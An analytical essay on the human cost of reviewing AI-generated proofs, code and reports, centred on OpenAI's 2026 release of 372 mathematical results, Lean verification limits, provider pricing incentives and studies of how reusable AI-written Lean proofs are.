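# Do AI labs gain from releasing work that is hard for people to check? Incentives and the cost of human review

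## What makes an AI output hard to check, and who pays for checking it?

A provider is a company that trains AI models and sells access to them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Customers use the models to write mathematical proofs, computer code, legal drafts and research reports. A model can write a document in minutes that a specialist needs hours to read, and the specialist's time is no cheaper than before. Mathematicians met this problem early. Terence Tao, a mathematician, describes a shift from proof scarcity to proof abundance, with a growing mismatch between how fast people and machines can generate proofs, how fast anyone can verify them, and how fast anyone can digest them.

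Checking an output means establishing whether it is correct, which a person or a program can do. Digesting it means understanding it well enough to explain it, judge it and build on it. An output's review time is the number of hours people spend on both before they rely on it. An output is legible to the extent that a competent reader needs little time to check and digest it. By this definition, a dry, ugly proof that an expert can confirm in ten minutes is more legible than a graceful one that takes a week.

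### Wrong, unchecked, or not understood

An output can be wrong even after several rounds of the AI's own review. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes how this happened with three mathematical statements written by AI agents that researchers were using to build a library of statistical learning theory. One statement used the area of a rectangle as an upper limit on the area under a curve. That works if the curve only rises or only falls, because its value at one end is then its maximum, but this curve did neither. The agents could not prove the statements because they were false, and they responded by restructuring their attempts more and more aggressively. A person eventually showed that the statements were false by constructing counterexamples.

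An output can also be correct without anyone knowing it yet. The Erdős problems are a large collection of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a public website tracks which of them have been solved. After OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Tao reported an unprecedented backlog on the site of nearly twenty claimed full or partial solutions "pending assessment", up from one or two at a time. Some of those claims may well have been right, but until someone checked them, a correct solution was about as useful to a reader as an incorrect one, because the reader could not tell them apart.

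An output can also pass its check while nobody understands it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a fully computer-checked proof. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems with Levent Alpöge, had made three computer-checked results public and held back another because its check was still running. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow observed in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that mathematicians now use such checks as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up so that others can follow it. Until the write-up appears, other mathematicians know that the theorem is true but not why.

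How much that last gap matters depends on what the result is for. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that understanding is most of the value in academic mathematics, and that writing down an impenetrable solution "is barely progress at all". His example, which doesn't involve AI, is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the abc conjecture, a central question about whole numbers. Even granting that the proof is valid, other mathematicians have not been able to understand it fully, and it has had little of the impact one would hope for. Cohn complains that current models solve problems much better than they explain the solutions, which tend to be cryptic, ad hoc and full of elaborate calculation. He acknowledges that human work often passes through the same stage, but people try not to leave it there.

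AI output may be hard to check partly because it is long. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) proposes measuring how comprehensible a proof is by its size relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. A proof can refer to a known concept by name, but if it never defines a recurring pattern, it has to spell the pattern out each time. AI-written proofs can grow long in this way. Letovsky, a computer scientist rather than a mathematician, raises as an open question whether the hard proofs have shorter, equivalent versions. If they do, a provider has some choice over how easy its output is to read.

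### What a Lean check covers

The computer checks in these examples used Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Lean is based on a roughly century-old idea from David Hilbert, who defined a proof as a list of formal statements in which each is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule (Nesterov, 2026, *Can AI truly prove anything?*). Few mathematicians write proofs this way because it is so tedious, but with Lean, software does the tedious work. A small program called the kernel checks the finished proof and accepts it only if every step follows. The kernel is the part that users have to trust, and the proof itself can come from anywhere, including an AI model (Freer and Subramanian, 2026, *Lean*). A successful check is a strong guarantee that a formal statement follows from the axioms, and no expert has to read the proof to get it.

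Lean's checker does not certify that the formal statement is the one people had in mind. In Lean's natural numbers, subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a theorem meant to be about differences can end up stating something else. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of open problems written in Lean, lists this among several ways a formal statement can differ from the intended one. Some of these errors arise before anyone uses Lean, such as when a typo spreads through the literature or the original author writes something he clearly did not mean. *Lean Atlas* (2026) uses the term "semantic hallucination" for a formal statement that passes Lean's checker, perhaps with a complete proof, but differs in meaning from the intended mathematics.

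The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks, and it treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs like deliberately deceptive ones when choosing which check to use. In the strictest check, a person writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file, and a separate tool confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. Human error in the trusted file is still listed as one of the remaining risks, so someone who knows the subject has to read the statement, though this is usually much faster than reading the proof.

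A Lean check also doesn't verify a written explanation that accompanies the formal proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) demonstrates this with a small theorem about a polynomial. A user gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a proof that miscounted how often each root occurs and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model found the right counts on its own and returned a Lean proof that passed, but the user's written proof was still wrong. In another test, the written proof was correct, and the model's Lean proof was valid but used a completely different argument.

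Lean can take over most of the checking, but its check doesn't teach anyone why the theorem holds. Formal proofs can be far longer than ordinary ones (one commenter on Fortnow's post put the ratio at around 1,000 for some results in complexity theory, in a system similar to Lean), so reading one through is rarely a good way to learn from it. Lean community's Zulip chat archive (2025) includes a remark by Tao that machine-generated proofs may pass every test and still lack the insight people gain from working out a proof themselves.

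### How providers charge

The most direct way to buy AI output is by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same prices, and both models cost a fifth less than their predecessors. At these rates, 50,000 tokens of output, roughly a short book, cost $2. The bill depends on the amount of text, not its quality. OpenAI notes that asking a model to reason harder doesn't change the price per token but can increase the number of tokens. Customers also pay again when they give output back to the model. Asking it to explain that same short book costs 40 cents for the input, plus the cost of the explanation.

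Many people pay a flat subscription instead. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month, each with a usage allowance. Within that allowance, asking for another explanation costs the subscriber nothing but uses some of the provider's computing, so the provider has a reason to prefer less use, the opposite of its incentive under token billing. The reversal is only partial, because a subscriber who exhausts the allowance can buy credits for some features or move to a more expensive plan.

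The third arrangement is to pay per completed task. Intercom, a customer-support company, charges $0.99 for each conversation that its AI agent resolves and nothing for the rest, according to TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works*. The same article cites a report in The Information that OpenAI has offered similar terms to a few of its largest customers, at undisclosed prices. Task billing makes the provider cover the cost of failed attempts, which the customer pays for under token billing. This works when both sides can agree on what counts as success, as they usually can for a support conversation. For a long report or a proof, deciding whether the task is complete may require the review that the customer was hoping to avoid.

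### The full cost of using an output

None of these prices includes the reader's time. A buyer who wants to know what an output really costs has to add it, along with the risk that a mistake gets through:

**full cost = price of generation + (review hours × reviewer's hourly wage) + (chance of a missed error × cost of that error)**

Suppose a business report costs $2 to generate, an expert paid $100 an hour needs three hours to review it, and there is a 5% chance that she misses an error that would cost $5,000. These figures are invented for illustration. Now suppose a clearer version of the same report takes her one hour to review, with everything else unchanged.

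| Invented figures | Hard to read | Clearer |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | $2 | $2 |
| Review at $100 an hour | $300 | $100 |
| Missed error (5% of $5,000) | $250 | $250 |
| Full cost | $552 | $352 |

In the first column, the provider's price is well under 1% of the total. Halving that price would save the buyer only $1, compared with $200 from the clearer text. The buyer should therefore be willing to pay up to $202 for the clearer version, about a hundred times the price of the other one.

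The last row of the calculation may be wrong because it assumes that the expert catches as much in one hour as she did in three. If smooth prose makes her less watchful and the chance of a missed error rises from 5% to 9%, the expected loss rises by $200 and the saving is gone. Clarity helps this buyer only if it makes errors easier to see, or at least no harder.

Legibility can also determine whether a buyer reviews the report. If 9% of such reports contain the $5,000 error before review, using one unread has an expected cost of $452. Reviewing the hard version brings the expected cost to $552, so a buyer who compares the two skips the review. With the clearer version, the expected cost with review is $352, which is less than the cost of using the report unread.

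The same formula gives a different result for a theorem with a Lean proof. Once somebody has confirmed that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, the chance of a missed error becomes small and checking takes fewer hours. A buyer who needs to know why the theorem holds still has to spend hours digesting the proof, but an engineer who only needs to know that it is true may not have to.

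### When someone else does the checking

The discussion so far has assumed a single buyer who pays all three parts of the cost and so has good reason to care about legibility. But often one person generates an output and another checks it. An author sends an AI-written proof to a journal, where a referee, usually unpaid, has to work through it. A programmer submits AI-written code to a project maintained by volunteers, who have to review it. An employee forwards a forty-page AI report to colleagues who have to read it before a meeting the next morning.

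If the report in the invented example were a manuscript, the author would pay $2, the referee would give up three hours worth $300, and anyone relying on the published result would bear the risk of a missed error. A clearer version that cost $3 to generate would cost the author an extra dollar and save the referee $200 worth of time. Economists call such costs externalities because they fall on people who took no part in the decision that caused them. The problem is milder inside a company because the employer pays for both the AI and the colleagues' time. The employer therefore has a reason to notice when the cost of that time grows, even if the employee who used the AI does not.

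Tao (2026) points out in *Math 2.0* that people can increasingly often get a solution to an open problem by prompting a model, without any special expertise. Someone without that expertise may be unable to check the result and can only pass it on, which leaves more of the checking to other people. Those people get little in return because, as Cohn notes, mathematicians give less credit for following up on a discovery or polishing it than for making it, even to someone who understands it better than the discoverer did.

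AI providers themselves now publish work for others to digest, most visibly in October 2026, when OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. This raises the question of whether a provider gains when its output is hard for people to check. According to the recurring-demand argument, it does, because customers who cannot understand what they have bought must buy more AI use to digest it. Buyers who cannot judge the work even afterwards (economists call such work a credence good) are also poorly placed to object. The opposing argument is that customers care about the full cost, in which their own hours outweigh the provider's price many times over, and will move to whichever provider wastes fewer of them. OpenAI at least advertises as if this were true, promoting GPT-6 Astra as needing fewer tokens and fewer retries, with "less rework and lower cost per task".

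## What happened when OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on GitHub, covering 372 open problems in fields from number theory to mathematical physics. An AI model not yet available to customers produced all of them. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates this at 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000 per result. For most results, OpenAI gave only a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). If a specialist paid $100 an hour spends one working week reading such a result, the review costs $4,000, so reading a proof can easily cost more than generating it.

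The three-hour figure covers only the results OpenAI published. Its model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), so roughly one in eleven led to a published result. If the failed attempts used as much computing as the successful ones, each published result took roughly thirty hours of computing.

OpenAI claims a full solution for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. The results include 78 counterexamples, each showing that a conjecture is false. None of the results settles a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that carry a million-dollar prize (The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, 2026). But Leech and colleagues rate at least three of them as worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

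One of the results that drew the most attention concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. These zeros lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis states that they are all on its centre line. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver along each edge that narrows with height. OpenAI's model excluded them from an eighth of the strip on each side, in a 199-page paper. OpenAI says this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it may have taken far more than three hours of computing.

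### Lean proofs, errors and promises

Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. The figure seems to count manuscripts rather than problems. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, gives it as 300 main results out of the 719 manuscripts left after OpenAI withdrew three. In the first days, readers had to trust the written arguments for the rest or work through them. OpenAI warned in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on Lance Fortnow's website that marks which groups of papers have a Lean proof. OpenAI promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them, so the 42% describes early October only.

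On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Some statements take much more work to check than others. The formal statement of the zeta result leaves little room for a mismatch, because it is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function in Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics written in Lean. A reader has much more to check when a theorem needs a page of new definitions.

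The first errors came to light within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. By 10 October OpenAI had repaired another 14 manuscripts. Leech and colleagues call such repairs normal for research at the frontier. The 17 affected manuscripts are about 2% of the 722, but this counts only errors found in four days, so the true error rate could be much higher.

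Some of the papers rely on others in the release, which gives reviewers more to read. One is a 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, the question of whether an algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the release, so a mathematician who wants to check it has to check two more unfamiliar papers first.

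OpenAI promised to improve the citations, exposition and presentation of its papers in future releases. For the 722 manuscripts already online, it offered a procedure for revisions and more Lean proofs. It also said that it would fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on understanding major results produced by AI. It published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, and said that it had drawn on the advice of an independent group of mathematicians.

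### What readers found

The best account of trying to read one of these papers comes from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding an approximate answer even slightly better than a standard method's is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computer science. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own as rumours of an AI proof spread. OpenAI released its proof on 6 October with a Lean certificate.

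Moshkovitz started reading it that night and texted her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who published her messages in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She complained that many of its citations were irrelevant, and that it invoked earlier work without explaining how that work could apply, given known results that seemed to rule it out. She also found the proof's new recursive construction strange. She had hoped for a more natural one, and still suspects that a proof using it exists.

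So Moshkovitz put questions to GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI already sold. A proof like this one builds a test for proposed solutions. Early on, a reader wants to know the test's completeness, which is roughly how often it accepts a good solution, and its soundness, which is a limit on how often it accepts when no good solution exists. Moshkovitz asked Astra for reasonable versions of both for one component of the proof, and it supplied them "by combining claims from all over the paper".

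If Astra's answer was right, the information was already in the paper but scattered. Gathering it before publication would have been easy, since a model on sale to the public could do it in reply to a question. If the answer was wrong, Moshkovitz had a new problem, an error that the Lean certificate would not catch because it covers the theorem and not a model's summary of how the proof works. In either case, a reader was using an OpenAI model to read an OpenAI paper, as the recurring-demand argument predicts. But one reader on one night is weak evidence for that argument, and she could have used another company's model.

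Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, reported a harsher verdict in The Conversation, in a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) posted on Mastodon. A senior colleague of hers had found one of his favourite problems on the list and tried to read the solution. He told her that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". An author who wants a journal to publish a paper has to rewrite it until somebody can follow it. OpenAI posted its papers directly, so no editor could require clearer writing before they were published.

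Other mathematicians had an easier time. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects responses from the first three days, and one of the most admiring is from Roman Sauer. He found his favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics, in the solutions to two problems that seemed to him as far apart as they could be. He called the solutions "deeply creative". People also read the zeta paper quickly. Within two days, the number theorist Frank Calegari had posted a digest of it and some of the other results. By 10 October, according to Leech and colleagues, someone outside OpenAI had rerun the Lean check and a follow-up paper had appeared.

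Sauer recognised his own technique, whereas Moshkovitz faced a construction unlike anything in her field. That difference and uneven writing probably each explain part of why they reacted differently. Henry Wilton, who cares about at least a dozen of the problems, took a quick look, thought the write-ups "vary wildly in quality", and expected that checking and digesting the proofs of all of them would take months. These first impressions cover only a few papers, so they show that some were very hard for the right expert to read, but not how many.

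### Should OpenAI have published them this way?

Three weeks before the release, Henry Cohn published an essay on technical debt that anticipated much of the criticism. Programmers say a team takes on technical debt when it ships hasty code that someone will have to clean up later. Cohn sees the "math slop" that AI models often produce as the mathematical version.

Cohn's complaint is based on an unwritten agreement among mathematicians. They publish lists of open problems to guide others toward promising questions, and in return, anyone who solves one does their best to help everyone else understand the solution. Cohn's example is Maryna Viazovska, who won a Fields Medal for solving a problem he had worked on for many years. He would have liked to solve it himself, but he considers her solution a clear gain for everyone, including him, because it opened up lines of work he could join. By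 this standard, OpenAI used the guidance and delivered the answers but left most of the explaining to others.

Cohn also argues that nobody understands a proof deeply by passively reading it, however well written it is; mathematicians have to take the ideas apart and rebuild them. This limits how much of that work OpenAI, or any author, could have done for them. A better-written Unique Games paper would have saved Moshkovitz some miserable hours, but she would still have had to work through the strange construction herself.

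The Association for Human Mathematics, which condemned the release, went further, writing in its statement that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". Many people mocked this sentence online, including Aaronson, who imagined the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had asked *him* to prove all those bizarre identities. Points made by Cohn and Wilton make the sentence easier to defend. Cohn says that people mistake open problems for requests for help. Wilton calls them a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or even centuries, which gives the field long-term goals and a way to measure progress. A company that solves hundreds of them in one day uses up some of that resource, whether or not its proofs are correct.

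Aaronson gives three replies to people who object to OpenAI solving the problems at all. He says these critics haven't explained why holding back would serve the public rather than mathematicians' careers. He also argues that anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem, even a hated corporation, and that nobody could enforce a ban once anyone with a ChatGPT or Claude subscription can do the same. He wants mathematicians to keep pressing AI companies to behave better, and he isn't defending OpenAI's conduct in general.

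In *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Oxford mathematician András Juhász responds to critics by comparing mathematics to cancer research. Hardly anyone, he argues, would accept it if cancer researchers refused a cure that AI could find in weeks because they valued the understanding they gained from running experiments. If the open problems of mathematics don't matter to the public, it is awkward to ask the public to pay for work on them, and if they do matter, keeping AI away from them does harm. He adds that solved problems usually lead to deeper questions, so he doesn't expect mathematicians to run out of goals.

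This is a good argument against banning AI from mathematics, but a weaker one for what OpenAI did in October. Juhász says that the public gains new techniques to study when a model produces a "checkable, human-readable proof". The October papers with Lean certificates are checkable, but Moshkovitz and Lee's colleague dispute that they are human-readable. Aaronson expects mathematicians to do many new things with the ideas in the 372 results, but only "if and when" they understand them, unless they are happy to leave the understanding to AI as well. Someone could accept Aaronson's and Juhász's arguments for solving the problems and still agree with Cohn that OpenAI owed its readers better papers.

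The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton think better papers would not be enough if so many arrived at once. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading its proof, criticising it, generalising it and absorbing it into their own work. In November, *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) applied this argument to OpenAI's release, calling it "industrial pollution". The social process depends on attention, which is scarce. If a company floods the literature, they write, people are guaranteed to lose the race to separate signal from noise.

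"Guaranteed" is too strong, because Lean certificates let readers set aside much of the question of which results are true, and mathematicians don't have to read the papers in order. Leech and colleagues published a guide to the most important results four days after the release. But a Lean check doesn't show which of several hundred true theorems contains an idea worth a month of study. People still have to read the papers to find that out, and DeMillo and Lipton are right that posting a paper doesn't ensure that anyone will read it.

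### How digestion has gone since

OpenAI released two later results on 26 October, each with a computer-checked proof. They give some idea of how quickly experts can understand this kind of work.

One of the results refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The goal is to determine whether some choice of values for a set of yes-or-no variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination takes twice as long with each added variable. The hypothesis held that the time required must grow exponentially whatever method is used, and many results about the difficulty of other problems depended on it. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

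This gives one encouraging answer to Letovsky's question of whether hard AI proofs have shorter equivalents. A clearer proof could be found soon after OpenAI published the harder one, and other people did the work of finding it. The case may be unusually favourable. So many results depended on the hypothesis that a large group of experts had reason to set aside other work and study it. Anthropic had also posted a refutation, which gave them a second approach to compare. Most of the 372 October problems matter to a much smaller group.

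The other result concerns Yang–Mills theory, the physics of the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. OpenAI's model proved that the quantum version of the theory, without matter particles, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of a Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, as Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026). But Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote for the committee in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof depends on.

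Lean could not have caught that, because it checks whether a proof is valid, not whether the paper credits the people whose ideas it uses. Identifying those people takes someone who knows the literature. Lean also can't detect irrelevant citations, which Moshkovitz complained about. Missing or misleading references are discourteous, and they also make a paper harder to understand, because the earlier work is often the best place to learn how the new argument works.

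The dates put a rough upper limit on how much time the Yang–Mills review took. Five people working full time from 26 October to the end of November would have spent 25 person-weeks, and the real figure is probably much lower. If each of the 372 October results needed 25 person-weeks, reviewing them all would take about 180 person-years. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, puts the number of academic research mathematicians in the United States at roughly 8,000, so the review would take about 2% of their working time for one year. That is a lot, but they could do it. A release of the same size every month would take more than a quarter of their time, and they also teach, supervise students and do their own research.

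Very few people can read any particular paper, which is a worse problem that the average doesn't show. Only a handful of the 8,000 could have done what Moshkovitz did with the Unique Games proof on its first night. If those few are busy or discouraged, or decide that the paper isn't worth the trouble, other mathematicians' spare time doesn't help much.

They may also have good reason to wait. On 20 November Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function and of a wider family of related functions all lie on the centre line. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Someone reading one line a second without sleep would need more than six months to finish it. The result also makes the main theorem of OpenAI's 199-page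 zeta paper, which had appeared less than seven weeks earlier, a consequence of a much stronger one. The paper's methods may still be worth studying. But a number theorist who had put everything else aside in October to master the paper might hesitate to do the same for the next one, especially if a later model is likely to prove more or explain it better.

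## How much harder to read and reuse are AI-written proofs?

Moshkovitz and the others who complained in October had each tried only a few papers. Over the following weeks, several researchers measured AI-written proofs in bulk. They used the Lean code because a program can measure thousands of Lean proofs in less time than a person needs to read one.

The largest gap comes from a study of "compression debt", which is how much of a proof is written out in full instead of split into lemmas (smaller theorems that later proofs can cite). According to Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026), the study compared 192 main theorems by OpenAI's agents with those of 51 human-led projects and with Mathlib's 156,127 theorems. For statements of similar length, the agents' proofs were about twenty times as long. This figure warrants some caution because an AI model writes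 Barlark's articles with little supervision, and this one seems to draw only on the study's abstract.

### One toy proof, written three ways

Suppose the proof of a theorem about a whole number n uses, in three places, the fact that n(n + 1) is even. Say proving this fact takes 20 steps in Lean and the rest of the proof takes 10. Naming a fact takes one step, and so does each citation of it.

When a proof needs the same fact three times, a careless author proves it each time, naming and citing every copy. A tidier author proves it once inside the proof and cites it three times. A third author moves it into a separate lemma so that other theorems can use it.

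| Invented figures | Proved three times | Proved once inside the proof | Separate lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the theorem's proof | 76 | 34 | 13, plus 20 in the lemma |
| Facts proved inside the proof | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Can other theorems cite the fact? | No | No | Yes |

Compression debt is highest in the first version and lowest in the last. Barlark reports that both people and AI agents are less likely to build on a theorem with more compression debt. Among theorems of the same length, the agents build on ones with about as much debt as the ones people choose. The agents therefore seem to have similar preferences to human mathematicians when they use other people's theorems, but they seem to write proofs that both groups are less likely to build on.

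The link between debt and reuse may not be causal, though. A project's main theorem often has the longest proof and is also the final result, so nothing else builds on it. Some high-debt theorems may go unused because nobody needs them for anything else, regardless of how they were written.

### Repeated arguments

Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, looked for repetition in a random sample of 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's library. For each proof, a program calculates how long it would be if every intermediate fact were written out in full wherever the proof uses it. For the first two versions of the toy proof, that is 70 steps. The program then searches for a shorter layout that proves each repeated part only once, which here takes 34 steps. The reduction from 70 to 34 steps is the available compression, and the program calculates how much of it the proof author's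 own choices achieve, on a logarithmic scale.

Proving the fact three times realises 0% of the available compression, and proving it once realises 100%. An author who proves it once, cites it twice, then forgets and proves it again would use 53 steps and realise 39%. OpenAI's proofs realise slightly less than 39%.

| | Mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI | Sphere packing (AI-written) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
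| Compression realised | 73% | 61% | 31% | 14% |
| The same, in proofs without automation | 86% | 82% | 55% | 33% |
| Proofs made longer by their intermediate claims | 13% | 26% | 40% | 50% |

The sphere-packing proofs come from Gauss, an AI system built by Math Inc. The last row counts proofs that would get shorter if the author stopped naming intermediate facts and instead proved each one wherever it is needed. The first toy version is one of these, since it takes 76 steps and would take 70 without the names. OpenAI's model tends to name facts that it uses only once, which doesn't shorten the proof, and to leave other facts unnamed when naming them would have shortened it.

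The middle row is the fairer comparison because it leaves out proofs that call automated procedures. One such procedure in Lean is omega, which proves facts about whole-number arithmetic. The user types one word and Lean generates the detailed steps, which often repeat. Authors can't name the repeated pieces inside those steps, so counting them makes authors look careless. OpenAI's proofs call automation much more often than Mathlib's (21% of proofs against 4%), and leaving those proofs out narrows the gap. Among the remaining proofs, those from the human research projects are statistically indistinguishable from Mathlib's, while OpenAI's are still clearly worse than both. However, the human research sample is small, with 11 compiled projects from only two efforts.

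This waste adds so little length that a reader would hardly notice it, because most proofs contain little repetition. Aryal's averages imply that removing all of it would shorten a typical OpenAI proof by about 10%, or 20% at most. For Mathlib, the range is 2% to 6%.

Aryal's program misses an important kind of waste because it counts only identical repetitions. If the toy theorem needed the fact for three different numbers n, m and k, a mathematician would prove a general lemma and apply it three times. If a proof instead repeated the argument for each number, the program would count three different arguments and no repetition. Missing lemmas could therefore cause more waste than the program measures.

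Even so, Aryal's figures don't easily explain proofs that are twenty times as long. The median theorem in his OpenAI sample takes 27 steps, against 18.5 in Mathlib and 29 in the human research projects, so by this measure OpenAI's theorems are no longer than those in comparable human work. But Aryal counts every small lemma as a theorem, while the compression-debt study compared main theorems. The two results could both be right if the compression-debt study's lengths include the lemmas behind each main theorem. In that case, OpenAI's agents write lemmas of ordinary length but far too many of them. The 26 million lines in OpenAI's library, an average of about 50,000 per project, are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

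### Can anyone else use the pieces?

Many small pieces needn't be a problem if other people can use them. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compares four AI-generated libraries and two human-written ones with Mathlib. It counts "inline claims", which are facts proved inside a larger proof where no other theorem can cite them, as in the first two toy versions. Mathlib has 0.21 inline claims per theorem, the two human-written libraries have 0.31 and 0.64, and the AI-generated ones range from 0.81 to 3.22.

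Two of the libraries, CSLib and CSLib Frontier, cover theoretical computer science. People review every contribution to CSLib, which has 0.31 inline claims per theorem and a median proof length of 12 tokens. AI systems built CSLib Frontier on top of CSLib, and it has 1.61 inline claims per theorem and a median proof length of 34 tokens. Their shared subject makes this a better comparison than most, although the two libraries also differ in size and purpose.

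A high count of inline claims is weak evidence of anything peculiar to AI, because the count depends heavily on a proof's purpose. The Mathlib community keeps an archive of proofs that people write and review but don't intend as building blocks for other proofs. Those proofs have 0.89 inline claims per theorem, the same as Tau Ceti, the largest of the AI-generated libraries. When the goal is only to prove one result, there is little reason to turn each step into a lemma for others, whether a person or a model writes the proof.

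Lean authors can mark a lemma as private, which prevents other files from citing it. A mathematician who wants to use it elsewhere has to change the original file, copy the lemma or prove it again. In the AI-generated libraries, 14% to 37% of declarations (theorems, definitions and the like) are private, compared with 1% to 4% in the human-written libraries and Mathlib. The share is only 3.3% in the archive of one-off proofs, so the libraries' different purposes don't explain the gap.

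The evidence on reuse is more mixed. Asher and Pellegrino calculated the share of each library's text in declarations that exactly one other declaration uses. That share is 61% in Atlas and 51% in CSLib Frontier, both AI-generated, compared with 31% in Mathlib. But in PhysLib, a human-written physics library, the share is 43%, higher than in two of the four AI-generated libraries. The measure also doesn't count repeated citations within a declaration, so the toy lemma, cited three times by the same theorem, would count as used once.

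Asher and Pellegrino computed several dozen statistics and chose the most illustrative for the main text, so the contrast there is probably starker than it would be in a random selection. They haven't tested whether their statistics improve when a library becomes better organised, and they don't settle whether the statistics match what human reviewers mean by quality.

### Why agents leave the repetition in

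To turn the first toy version into the third, someone has to notice the repetition, write the lemma and delete the copies. In *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026) found that agents rarely do this kind of work unprompted. They replayed the histories of nine human Lean projects, with more than 6,000 saved changes. At each point they gave an agent the project as it then stood, told it to "take the next step", and compared its edits with what people had done.

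The agents mostly filled gaps in unfinished proofs, which Lean users mark with the word "sorry". Between 59% and 92% of the definitions the agents modified contained a "sorry", compared with 19% of those people modified. People removed 4,913 definitions over the nine projects, while the three agents removed between 57 and 618 each. When people changed an existing definition, the median edit was 20 characters, compared with 84 to 150 for the agents. Most human edits also touched connected parts of a proof, while most of the agents' edits were isolated.

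The agents also avoided the densely connected middle of a project more than people did, preferring to work near the basic definitions or the final theorem. The middle is where people build the intermediate lemmas that hold a proof together, and Gyevnár and DeDeo point out that a proof's core ideas are likely to be there. Some of the gap-filling was also premature, since people later changed the statement itself in 25% to 48% of the gaps the agents chose to fill.

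These results partly reflect the vague instruction to "take the next step", since filling marked gaps is a reasonable response to it. When agents in *OPAL* (2026) were explicitly told to tidy up Lean code, they typically removed 9.6 times as much as people had in the corresponding changes. The models Gyevnár and DeDeo tested, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are also all well behind the current ones. Their study is good evidence of what those agents did by default, but not of what a provider could get from a better model with better instructions.

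### From Lean code to human readers

None of these studies measured reading, and it is a large leap from findings about Lean code to conclusions about readers. Moshkovitz was struggling with a paper in English, not with the Lean file. In an appendix to *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* (2026), Ken Ono and Jujian Zhang of the company Axiom Math explain that a Lean file has to pass a type-checker, while a paper has to convey ideas to people. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) reports that an AI-written Lean proof of one International Mathematical Olympiad problem has 4,357 lines and is 16 times as long as the informal version.

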